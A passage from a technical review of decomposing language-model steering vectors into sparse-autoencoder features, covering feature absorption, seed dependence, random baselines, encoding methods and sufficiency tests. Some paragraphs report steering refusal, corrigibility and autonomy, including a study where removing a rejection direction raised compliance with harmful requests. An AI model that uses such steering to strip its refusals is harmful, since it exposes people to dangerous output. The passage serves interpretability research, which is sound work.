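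For refusal, this suggests training the SAE on conversations that contain refusals. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on chat data had refusal features that SAEs trained on general text lacked. However, a specialised SAE may represent other text badly, so it is less useful for checking whether a steering vector also contains something unrelated.

### Split, silent and mismatched features

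Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has learned the right features. Suppose that every request for malware is also harmful, and that the activation on such a prompt is g + s, where g represents general harmfulness and s represents malware specifically. An SAE with separate features for g and s has a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while one whose malware feature points along g + s reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only λ.

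The sparser solution leaves the general feature inactive on malware prompts but active on other harmful requests. This is called feature absorption. Bal reports that Chanin and colleagues found it in SAEs for real language models and could not eliminate it by changing the dictionary's size or sparsity. Someone who looked at the general feature's top examples would reasonably name it "harmful request" and miss the exceptions. The general feature's average strength in a mean difference over varied harmful prompts would be too low, because the malware feature and others like it would contain the rest of g.

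In a related fault called splitting, one concept becomes several specific features, perhaps with no general one left. Larger dictionaries have more room for these specific features. He et al. suspect that splitting and absorption are why their 65,000-feature SAEs for attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less reliably than their 16,000-feature ones, but they did not test this directly. Splitting makes a steering vector harder to interpret, because a concept that contributes a lot in total can appear as a dozen features that each contribute little.

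Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) may have found an example in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from its context. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, and a linear classifier on the full activations about 90%. The gap is not surprising, since the classifier has far more trained weights. But the features chosen on this dataset often failed on others, including yes/no questions, where different features worked well. Splitting would explain this, but the linear classifiers also transferred unevenly, so the model may have no single representation of answerability.

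Developers have tried to remove these faults by changing the SAE's design. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which also requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on its own. This favours general features, because a small dictionary has room for few specific ones. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE recovered somewhat more directions of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones, and it recovered no more in total than two of the other designs.

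A feature's direction can also match a concept that its strength fails to indicate. Bal matched known concepts in his toy model to the SAE entries with the closest directions, ignoring sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched entries were never active when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a poor one. One cause was that some concepts point in opposite directions, so an entry for one also matches the other perfectly if sign is ignored. But an entry's strength cannot go below zero, so it stays at zero when the opposite concept appears. Steering along the entry's direction, with the correct sign, still controlled that concept. His audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 found good matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the matched entries was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the toy cases show that a feature may be useful for steering even if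 its strength never indicates that the concept is present.

### A different seed, a different dictionary

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used to set its initial weights. If training recovered the model's own features, the seed would hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features varied with the seed in two other models and with another dataset. TopK SAEs, which avoid shrinkage, were less consistent across seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

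The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a model has far more concepts than the dictionary has entries, two SAEs could each learn a different selection of real ones. They could also divide the same concept in different ways, as feature splitting suggests. In either case, the list of features found for a behaviour depends on the SAE. Someone who finds five features behind refusal cannot conclude that refusal has five components, and should at least check whether an SAE trained with another seed produces similar features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

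### Comparisons with random baselines

Much of the case for SAEs rests on how interpretable their features are. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that learned features consistently beat simpler baselines on automated interpretability scores. A language model first describes a feature from texts on which it is active. A model then uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are.

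In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random weights. They trained SAEs on these models' activations, and in many settings the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. A random network still receives real text, so its activations reflect which words are present, and a feature for a particular word is easy to describe. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model computes.

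Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another a fixed random encoder. A third could adjust its random directions during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. Besides variance explained, the tests measured how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and whether editing features can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing others (the language people speak there). For one SAE design with 160 active features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

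| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An SAE whose directions were kept near their random starting values scored 0.88 on interpretability, almost the same as the fully trained SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on the standard tests does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

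The near-random version still leaves plenty of room for learning. A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, far above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions. Even the strictest limit tested, 0.95, allows 0.31. The good results of this version are therefore weak evidence that learned directions do not matter.

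The versions with fully fixed parts are a cleaner comparison, and in them training helps more than the headline result suggests. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fixed random directions improved on that score by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did. In the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-tie there reflects the test more than the SAEs. Across all the layers and designs with repeated runs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, predicted concepts significantly better in 21 and edited facts significantly better in 20.

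Fixed random directions also let the encoder learn when each feature should be active, which is all the interpretability score depends on. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Part of the criticism still holds, because random directions predicted concepts nearly as well as learned ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance.

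Defenders of SAEs have mostly blamed the tests. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the result on random transformers but thought the automated scoring explained part of it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the most widely used set of SAE tests and found two of them unfit for use. The others were noisier across repeated runs, and worse at distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. If a test can barely separate a good SAE from a bad one, neither a tie with a random baseline nor a good score is strong evidence of how much a trained SAE has learned.

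Korznikov and colleagues make a similar concession, describing their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. They recommend running the frozen versions alongside every new SAE. The same control would be useful when someone rewrites a steering vector in terms of SAE features. If a dictionary of random directions reproduces the vector's effect equally well, then reproducing it with SAE features is not evidence that the model uses those features.

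## Ways to write a steering vector as a sum of features

An SAE splits every activation into features and a reconstruction error. A mean-difference steering vector is calculated from activations, so splitting those activations also splits the vector. Researchers have used several other methods for this, and they can give quite different lists of features for the same vector.

### The feature part and the error part

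For any activation x,

x = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + ε(x)

where ε(x) is the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so averaging both sides over the prompts that show the behaviour gives

m₊ = W_dec f̄₊ + b_dec + ε̄₊

Here f̄₊ is the list of average feature strengths and ε̄₊ is the average error. The prompts without the behaviour give the same equation for m₋. Subtracting one from the other cancels the decoder bias, b_dec, and leaves

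v = W_dec(f̄₊ − f̄₋) + (ε̄₊ − ε̄₋)

The first term is the feature part of the steering vector and the second is the error part. Each entry of f̄₊ − f̄₋ is a feature's coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the feature is stronger on average when the behaviour is present, and negative if the feature is weaker.

This identity holds exactly for every SAE, even an untrained one, because the error is defined as whatever the SAE leaves out. It is therefore not evidence that the features are good. The important questions are how large the two parts are and what each does to the model.

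The encoder also has to process each activation before any averaging. Suppose a feature's value before the cutoff at zero is +5 on one prompt in ten and −5 on the rest. Its average strength is 0.5, but the average activation gives a value of −4, which the encoder turns into zero. The identity applies only to differences between averages. A vector from a classifier, or one trained directly, is not such a difference, so there is nothing to encode and subtract.

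*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) removes the error term on the assumption that the error is about the same for every token, which would make ε̄₊ and ε̄₋ equal. But Engels and colleagues found that much of the error varies with the activation. The 2025 study reports that ten features restored more than 90% of the original length, and that as many features as the model has dimensions restored about 99%. However, a rebuilt vector can have nearly the right length and still lack a component that matters. Any vector can normally be rebuilt from as many directions as there are dimensions.

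### A worked example

Suppose activations have only three dimensions and an SAE has three features and no decoder bias:

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | max(0, x₁) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | max(0, x₂) |
| 3 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | max(0, −0.8x₂ + 0.6x₃ − 2) |

Features 2 and 3 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. Let the activation with the behaviour be (3, 0, 1) and the one without it (1, 2, 0), so that v = (2, −2, 1).

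On the first activation, the feature strengths are 3, 0 and 0, and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0, 0), with an error of (0, 0, 1). On the second, the strengths are 1, 2 and 0, and the SAE reconstructs it exactly. Subtracting the second from the first gives coefficients of 2, −2 and 0, a feature part of (2, −2, 0) and an error part of (0, 0, 1).

Putting v itself through the encoder gives strengths of 2, 0 and 0.2. The coefficient of −2 becomes 0 because strengths cannot be negative, and feature 3 appears even though it was active on neither prompt. The result also depends on the vector's length, which is arbitrary in steering. Halving v removes feature 3, while doubling v raises the feature's strength from 0.2 to 2.4.

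Suppose too that later layers produce the behaviour in proportion to x₁ + 4x₃. Adding v raises this sum by 6, with 2 coming from the feature part and 4 from the error part. So the feature part has 8/9 of the vector's squared length but produces only 1/3 of its effect on the behaviour.

The squared lengths add up here because the two parts, p and e, are perpendicular. In general,

‖v‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖e‖² + 2 p·e

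so a feature part with 90% of the squared length does not imply an error part with 10%. The effects on a weighted sum such as x₁ + 4x₃ do always add up, but a real model's behaviour is rarely so simple a function of its activations.

### Encoding the vector itself

Putting a steering vector straight through the encoder is the easiest method, but it fails badly in real models. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined why, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Their main case was corrigibility, with 290 pairs of prompts to make the vector and 50 to test it. In one question, the model is asked whether it would agree to be less helpful to users who don't pay. The researchers took the mean difference at layer 14, where steering worked best, and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,384 features, about 173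 of them active at a time.

For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. These were the five strongest features for each, with their strengths in brackets:

| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (95.04) | 4888 (89.06) |
| 2 | 15603 (36.34) | 15603 (35.94) |
| 3 | 12695 (22.64) | 7589 (19.80) |
| 4 | 7589 (18.89) | 15471 (11.84) |
| 5 | 2350 (11.35) | 2350 (10.74) |

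Any features active for a zero vector can only come from the encoder's bias, b_enc. Features 4888 and 15603 were also the top two for the six other behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tried, including refusal and sycophancy. Without the zero vector for comparison, feature 4888 would look like the main component of all seven steering vectors.

The bias dominates partly because steering vectors have small norms. The encoder computes W_enc v + b_enc before the cutoff, and the first term is small when the norm of v is small. All seven steering vectors had smaller norms than the activations that Mayne and colleagues collected from 200,000 tokens of ordinary text.

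Lengthening the vector does not solve the problem. The offset that all activations share points strongly away from feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias to compensate, so the feature is normally near zero. A steering vector lacks the offset, so the bias makes the feature strongly active. Feature 4888 has a strength of about 89 for a zero vector, and the corrigibility vector adds only about 6. A vector ten times as long would add about 60, bringing the feature to about 149, still far from its usual value near zero.

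Subtracting the zero vector's list from the steering vector's would remove much of this distortion. Feature 12695, which is not in the zero vector's top five, would then stand out. But the list would still have no negative coefficients, which Mayne and colleagues consider the more fundamental problem. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. Among the 100 features with the largest average differences, between 44 and 58 had negative coefficients, depending on the behaviour (47 for refusal).

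Mayne and colleagues infer that steering vectors work partly by reducing features. A near-even split between positive and negative coefficients is weak evidence for this, because swapping the labels of the two sets of prompts reverses every sign, and about half would be negative if neither sign were favoured. They also did not test whether the negative coefficients affect behaviour. Direct encoding does, however, leave out about half of what separates the two sets.

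When direct encoding misses a negative coefficient, it can also wrongly give another feature a positive one. Feature 14004 was strongly active on prompts without corrigibility but not on those with it, so its coefficient should be negative. Direct encoding set it to zero and gave a positive coefficient to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004. Features 2 and 3 in the worked example behave the same way.

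Which of the two descriptions is right may depend on the activation the vector is added to. Adding v = (2, −2, 1) to the activation (1, 2, 0) lowers feature 2 from 2 to 0 and leaves feature 3 inactive. Adding it to (1, 0, 0) leaves feature 2 at 0 and raises feature 3 to 0.2. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility in general terms and doubt that a steering vector always has the same interpretation for every activation.

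Adding a vector that consists of exactly one SAE feature to an activation also changes many other features. Kazei added the direction of feature 2191, the feature for the opening word "As", to 402 activations from wrong answers. That feature's strength rose in proportion to the length of the added vector. When the vector was about 0.9 times as long as the activation, only 26% of the features active before or after the addition were active both times. The longest vector reduced a feature associated with hedging to zero.

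### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations with and without the behaviour separately and then subtracting the results, as the identity requires, but they left the test for later work. With this method, the encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative coefficients.

They were concerned that this needs two reconstructions per difference, which could increase the effect of SAE error. But the errors are subtracted too, so the average error that the two sets share cancels. Only the error that varies with the behaviour, or with anything else that separates the prompts, remains.

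Google DeepMind's researchers had already used this method on the steering vector for weddings in GPT-2 XL. They listed the features that were stronger on "I talk about weddings constantly" than on "I do not talk about weddings constantly". At the word "weddings", these included two features for weddings, with contributions of length 63 and 37, and others for plurals and for the word's second half. At the space that padded the shorter prompt, a feature for spaces had a contribution of length 64. Such features describe the vector correctly, because it contains the difference in padding. A good decomposition can therefore consist mostly of features unrelated to the intended behaviour.

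Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to refusal in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They took activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, reconstructed each with an SAE, and took the difference between the average harmful and harmless reconstructions. This difference is exactly the feature part in the identity. They compared two SAEs with 32,768 features each, one trained on general text and the other on chatbot conversations. The feature part from the conversation SAE was much closer to the original mean difference in both direction and squared error.

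The features themselves also differed. These were the three largest coefficients in each SAE, with the researchers' interpretations:

| Training text | Coefficient | When the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.55 | end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Conversations | 0.92 | the same, often with sexual content |
| Conversations | −0.79 | end of a harmless instruction |
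| General text | 1.18 | formatting tokens, often after the assistant's answer |
| General text | 0.99 | line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| General text | −0.84 | end of a harmless instruction |

Both lists describe the same model and the same 64 pairs. Someone with only the general SAE might conclude that refusal is related to chemistry. The researchers looked at these features only briefly. They also trained just one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

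Before comparing coefficients, they rescaled the features so that every decoder direction had length one. Without this step, a coefficient of 2 on a direction of length 0.1 would look more important than a coefficient of 1 on a direction of length 1, although it contributes a fifth as much to the vector.

### Searching the decoder's directions

Another approach ignores the encoder and treats the decoder as a list of directions. Google DeepMind's researchers call this inference-time optimisation. Matching pursuit, the simplest version, finds the direction with the largest inner product with v, subtracts that direction scaled by the inner product, and repeats on the remainder. It never revises a coefficient already chosen, which causes mistakes when directions overlap. Gradient pursuit also readjusts all the chosen coefficients at each step, and it runs efficiently on the chips used for language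 models.

Pursuit doesn't use an encoder, so no encoder bias distorts the result. It also works on any vector, including one from a classifier. But Google DeepMind's published version of gradient pursuit replaces negative coefficients with zero, to match the SAE. For v = (2, −2, 1), it chooses feature 3 with a coefficient of 2.2, then feature 1 with a coefficient of 2, and can't improve further. These two features account for 98% of the squared length, compared with 89% for the feature part. However, one of them was active on neither prompt, and the method misses the feature whose activation fell.

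Pursuit and the encoder can give different results even without negative coefficients. In Google DeepMind's tests on ordinary activations, the two methods gave similar strengths to strong features, but their strengths for weak features were almost uncorrelated. The researchers did not know whether weak activations are noise or whether one method detects them better. They saw no clear difference in interpretability when they checked by eye. Anthropic had raised the concern that powerful search methods might find tidy combinations that the network does not use, but the Google DeepMind researchers considered this less serious when the directions come from an ordinary SAE.

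A small remainder is not very informative by itself. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates two standard results: matching pursuit's error falls with every step, and its approximation converges to the part of the vector that lies in the span of the dictionary's directions. When the dictionary has many times more directions than the vector has dimensions, that part is normally the entire vector, whether the vector encodes refusal or is random. So the useful measure is how quickly the error falls compared with a control.

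*Line of Sight* (2025) approximates 50 steering vectors as sums of sparse autoencoder features, with random vectors as a control. The steering vectors are mean differences between classes of image in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes images as well as text. A search adjusted the coefficients, which could be negative, to match each vector's direction closely while using few features. Fewer than 100 of some 32,000 features gave a good match, whereas random vectors were much harder to approximate. With only 20 features, the rebuilt vectors steered about as well as the originals.

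The study also checked which images activated the chosen features, which pursuit alone does not do. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of the class that the vector steers towards, and those with negative coefficients were active on images of the class it steers away from. This makes it less likely that the search merely found a convenient combination of unrelated directions. However, image classes are easier to define than a behaviour like refusal, and the two sets of images in each pair showed different kinds of object.

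Kissane and colleagues combined the two approaches. They kept the k features with the largest absolute coefficients in the feature part, then used linear regression to find new coefficients that brought the sum as close as possible to the true mean difference. One feature from the conversation SAE did better than 32 from the general SAE. Starting with features that actually change between the prompts avoids the problem with feature 3 in the example, and the regression can correct strengths that the SAE made too small.

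But the new coefficients no longer measure how much each feature changed, because the regression also fits the error part. If a missing concept overlaps with one of the chosen directions, the regression counts it toward that feature's coefficient. The more features the regression may use, the more of the error it can assign to them. In the worked example, a regression on features 1 and 2 leaves their coefficients at 2 and −2, while a regression on all three fits v perfectly and gives feature 3 a coefficient of 1.67.

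| Method, applied to v = (2, −2, 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared length unexplained | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode v | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 46% | 41% |
| Encode, then subtract | 2 | −2 | 0 | 11% | 33% |
| Gradient pursuit, no negatives | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2% | 121% |
| Regression on all three features | 2 | −0.67 | 1.67 | 0% | 100% |

Of these methods, only encoding and then subtracting correctly describes how the features changed, but it reproduces the smallest share of the steering effect. Most of the effect depends on the third dimension, which the SAE failed to represent on these prompts. The other methods approximate that dimension with a feature that was not active. How well a vector's reconstruction steers is therefore not a reliable guide to whether its list of features is correct.

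### Ranking features by cosine similarity

Some researchers skip the sum and rank features by the cosine similarity between their directions and the vector. This is quick, doesn't depend on the vector's length, and can show both positive and negative alignment. But the top feature may not have been active. In the worked example, feature 3 comes first with 0.73, ahead of feature 1 with 0.67. Feature 2 has −0.67, so it is easy to overlook if the ranking considers only positive values. Cosine similarities also can't be read as coefficients, because ten features that point in almost the same direction will all rank highly even if the vector contains only one copy of what they represent.

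For these reasons, cosine similarity is more useful for making a shortlist. *CRaFT* (2026) describes a method by Yeo and colleagues that first selects features by their cosine similarity to refusal-related activations. It then ranks them by integrated gradients, which estimate a feature's effect on the output by adding up the effects of many small changes in its strength. The ranking takes later layers into account, which comparing directions cannot do.

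Kazei ranked features for his refusal direction in three ways: by encoding the direction, by comparing it with the decoder's directions, and by subtracting each feature's average strength on 402 wrong answers from its average strength on 147 refusals. Only feature 2191 was in the top eight on all three lists. The apology feature was in the top twenty on all three, but it never made the model open with an apology. Agreement between the rankings therefore gives some protection against the faults of any one of them, but it evidently doesn't show that a feature has the effect its name suggests. The third ranking also describes a different vector from the first two. They describe Kazei's steering direction, which came from a classifier, while the third describes the mean difference, and the cosine similarity between these two vectors was only 0.46.

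### Training an SAE on differences

An ordinary SAE has trouble with steering vectors because it was trained on activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs on differences between activations. They collected activations at every token of thousands of responses with and without a property. They then matched each activation from a response with the property to the most similar one in its batch from a response without it, and treated the difference as a small steering vector. The SAEs had 16 features, with about four active at a time, and no decoder bias, so every reconstruction is purely a sum of feature directions.

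Feature strengths still could not be negative, but this matters less for an SAE trained on differences, because it can learn one direction for differences that point towards a concept and another for those that point away from it.

Hiramatsu and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at two layers each. One dataset contrasted medical answers with general ones, and the other contrasted seriously harmful responses with safe ones. To interpret a feature, they steered the model with its direction and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed. They then used language models to discard directions that were irrelevant, redundant or poorly described, which left between two and seven of the 16. The directions from the harmful data included ones for cyberattacks, explosives and disinformation.

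They tested whether each direction had a consistent meaning by steering answers to 128 instructions and asking a language model to name the main concept that steering had introduced. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, these concepts were more similar on average for the new directions (0.29 to 0.55) than for the mean difference (0.14 to 0.24). In the eighth, the mean difference was mostly about cyberattacks and scored 0.50, above the directions' average of 0.44. Some of the advantage comes from the filtering, since randomly chosen single differences filtered in the same way also improved on the mean difference, though in most settings by less than the SAE's directions did.

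The harmful data also produced directions for rejecting requests, such as one that makes the model describe a request as illegal. Strengths can't be negative, so any direction that is ever active adds to the average reconstruction unless other directions cancel it. Hiramatsu and colleagues concluded that the "unsafe" mean difference partly pushes the models towards refusal. This would explain why steering with it failed to make them more compliant with harmful requests in three of four cases. After the researchers removed the rejection direction, the compliance score in Qwen's middle layer rose from 0.057 to 0.352. The other three gains were much smaller, and in Llama's later layer the score stayed below the unsteered model's.

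They also rescaled the vector to its previous length after removing the rejection direction, which strengthened everything left in it. Comparing this with removing other directions would help separate the effect of losing the rejection direction from the effect of strengthening the rest.

This approach avoids the distortions of direct encoding, but it does without a general dictionary. Sixteen directions learned from one contrast cannot show whether a vector also contains an unrelated feature that the model uses elsewhere, and their names describe their effect on the output, not when the model uses them. The new SAE also has its own reconstruction error. Finally, one negative activation can be the closest match for many positive ones, so the average of the paired differences, which the directions decompose, is close but not identical to the usual mean difference, m₊ − m₋.

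### What a feature count measures

Papers that decompose a steering vector often report how many features account for most of it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) does this for five vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, each for a different trait of an AI agent. In the vector for autonomy (acting without asking the user), 48 of the SAE's 16,384 features account for half the squared length, 147 for 80% and 315 for 95%. Yap calls all five vectors "extremely sparse" because less than 1% of the features account for half the squared length of each.

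The count of 48 is less impressive when compared with the 64 features this SAE keeps active at a time. It is three-quarters of that number, and 315 is about five times that number. Against a random baseline, 48 is very few. If all 16,384 weights came from a normal distribution, the largest 2,000 or so, about 12%, would account for half of the sum of the squared weights. But most features are probably never active on the prompts for a given trait. If only 1,000 were, the same baseline would be about 120, and the vector would be only moderately concentrated.

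The figures also reveal nothing about reconstruction error, because of how Yap made the vectors. He encoded the activations, trained a linear classifier on the feature strengths to recognise the trait, and multiplied the classifier's weights by the decoder's directions:

v = W_dec w

where w is the list of weights. Such a vector is a sum of features by construction, so its error part is zero even if the SAE misses most of what produces the trait. Yap did not compare his vectors with mean differences, which would have had an error part.

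The squared coefficients add up to the vector's squared length only if the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one. In the worked example, the regression fits v exactly, but its squared coefficients sum to 7.2, while the squared length of v is 9. When directions overlap, a feature's share of the squared length depends on how one divides the overlap.

The number of features needed to account for half a vector's squared length also doesn't predict whether the vector will steer. Yap suggests that the autonomy vector may work so well because it is concentrated in few features, but his other results don't fit this pattern. The risk-calibration vector needed 83 features and the vector for eagerness to use tools needed 113. Both came from the same layer and the same SAE, and their classifiers were equally accurate. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools on its own initiative.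 The risk vector, though more concentrated, made the model ask the user for help less often but didn't make it do anything else instead.

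## Whether the rebuilt vector still steers

A list of features explains a steering vector only if those features produce the vector's effect. Mayne and colleagues require this before treating a vector rebuilt from SAE features as an interpretation of the original. Researchers test it by steering with each vector and comparing how the model behaves. Some rebuilt vectors have worked better than the originals and others have done almost nothing, partly because researchers have run the comparison in different ways.

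### The test of sufficiency

Let m(u) be some measure of the behaviour when the vector u is added to the activations, such as the share of prompts that the model refuses, and let m(0) be its value without steering. The recovered effect of u, relative to the original vector v, is

recovered effect = (m(u) − m(0)) / (m(v) − m(0))

A value of 1 means u has as much effect as v, 0 means it has none, and a negative value means it pushes the model in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues' faithfulness score for sets of connections has the same form.

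A full test compares five vectors: the original, the feature part, the few largest features, the error part, and a random vector as long as the original. The worked example from the previous section had v = (2, −2, 1) and a behaviour proportional to x₁ + 4x₃, which gives these values:

| Vector | Length | Recovered effect, unscaled | Recovered effect, scaled to length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 100% | 100% |
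| Feature part, (2, −2, 0) | 2.83 | 33% | 35% |
| Feature 1 alone, (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| Error part, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 67% | 200% |
| Random vectors | 3 | 0% on average | 0% on average |

The unscaled figures measure how much of the original vector's effect each piece supplies, while the scaled figures measure how effective each direction is for its length. Feature 1 has more effect than the whole feature part at equal length, because feature 2 adds length without affecting the behaviour. A reader who saw only the scaled figures might think that the error part does twice as much as the vector it came from.

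The unscaled effects of the feature part and the error part add up to 100% only because the behaviour in the example is a weighted sum. Real models have thresholds and ceilings, so the two effects can total more or less than 100%. Kazei's steering vector raised the share of refusal openings from 10% to 97% at full strength and to 50% at a third of that strength. The weaker vector therefore had 46% of the full effect, and three such vectors tested separately would appear to recover 138%. Feature 2191 changed none of the 30 next words at a strength of 200 and all of them at 750, so a vector strong enough to change behaviour could be split into two parts that each fall below the threshold and recover nothing. Even if the features recover 90% of an effect, the error part could produce more than 10% on its own.

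A recovered effect of 1 also doesn't show that two vectors work the same way. Kazei got about the same share of completed refusals, roughly one in three, whether he pushed along feature 2191 or along the steering vector. But he also got that share by writing the opening words into the answer without changing the activations.

A better reason to think that the steering vector works through feature 2191 is the size of its component along that feature's direction. Kazei applied the vector at a strength of 1,500, and its cosine similarity with the feature's direction is 0.25, so the component had a strength of about 375. Steering with the feature alone did nothing at a lower strength than this and always worked at a higher one. The component could therefore supply much of the vector's effect, even though it accounts for only 6% of the vector's squared length. Removing it and steering with the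 rest would test this directly.

### Matching strength and damage

The ranking of two vectors can reverse when the steering strength changes, so the choice of scale needs a justification. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, measures strength in multiples of the mean difference. In the layers it used, the activations had norms of 244 to 391, and the mean differences had norms of 33 to 59. One unit on the activations' scale would have been about seven times the mean difference, enough to produce degenerate text.

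Scaling by the activation's length is also complicated because that length varies between tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an average length of 1,577 over the prompt in a Qwen model but about 840 over the answer. A push of 1,000 is therefore 63% of the average length over the prompt and 119% over the answer. The same study steers with several features by adding their unit-length directions and multiplying the sum by a single coefficient. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum of 16 of them is four times as long as one, so a set of features can outperform a single feature simply because the push is larger.

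Steering two features by the same amount can have different effects because their directions may overlap with those of other features. When a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of c with a neighbour's, adding α of the first also adds about αc along the second. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows a feature with many close neighbours reaching the threshold for refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated one. When a feature steers well by itself, some of the effect may therefore come from its neighbours.

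Researchers also have to compare vectors at strengths that damage the model's fluency equally. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, and an answer that just repeats one word can still pass a keyword test. *Steering grids* checks for this with several measures, including a detector for degenerate text, vocabulary diversity and the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Google DeepMind's researchers used a simpler method. They tried each vector at many strengths, recorded how often it succeeded and how much it raised the model's loss on ordinary text, and compared vectors at equal loss.

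The random vectors show how much of an effect comes from the length of the added vector. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei's refusal vector turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals at 0.31 times the activation's length, while two random vectors of the same length turned 3% to 7%. At 0.92 times, the refusal vector reached 40%, but the random vectors reached as much as 20%. The formula for recovered effect doesn't subtract the random vectors' effect, so a weak rebuilt vector tested at high strength may look partly successful even if a random vector of the same length would do as well.

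### Anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL

Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tried most of these comparisons on two of Turner and colleagues' steering vectors. The anger vector is the difference between the activations on "Anger" and on "Calm" just before layer 20. They added it to a prompt that begins "I think you're". The most active feature at the end of the word "Anger" was clearly about anger, judging by the texts that activated it and the words it made more likely. It accounted for 16% of the summed activation of all features at that token. Yet adding this feature alone produced more continuations with angry words than adding the full vector did, for the same increase in loss.

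The 16% probably understates the feature's share of the steering vector, because it describes the activation on "Anger" before the activation on "Calm" is subtracted, which would mostly cancel features active on both. But the angriest continuations came from pushing the feature to just over 30 times its strength in the SAE's reconstruction. The experiment therefore shows that the anger direction is enough to produce angry continuations at that strength, but not how much of the original vector's effect came from the small amount of that direction it contained.

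The wedding vector's feature part steered notably worse than the original vector at medium strengths but slightly better at low and high ones, so a single figure can't summarize how much of the effect it recovered.

The vector that Conmy and Nanda made from interpretable features alone was worse than the original at every level of damage. To see what it lacked, they narrowed the wedding vector down to the last three token positions and the ten strongest features at each. Using only features from "I talk about weddings constantly" again steered poorly, but adding three to five features that were active only in the negated sentence improved the vector drastically. The first three of these added features seemed to represent the word "constantly". They may have affected the model in some unexpected way, or the measure of success may have been at fault. Either way, the features' names were a poor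 guide to which ones were needed for steering.

They had more success starting from the original vector and removing directions from it. Removing two directions for spaces, which came only from the padding, made the model talk more about weddings at equal loss. The space features may simply have disrupted the model, so that it could be steered more strongly without them. They need not have worked against weddings in the way that the rejection component found by Hiramatsu and colleagues seems to have worked against compliance. Removing directions also doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the vector well, because everything the SAE fails to represent stays in the vector.

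### Task vectors and fitted coefficients

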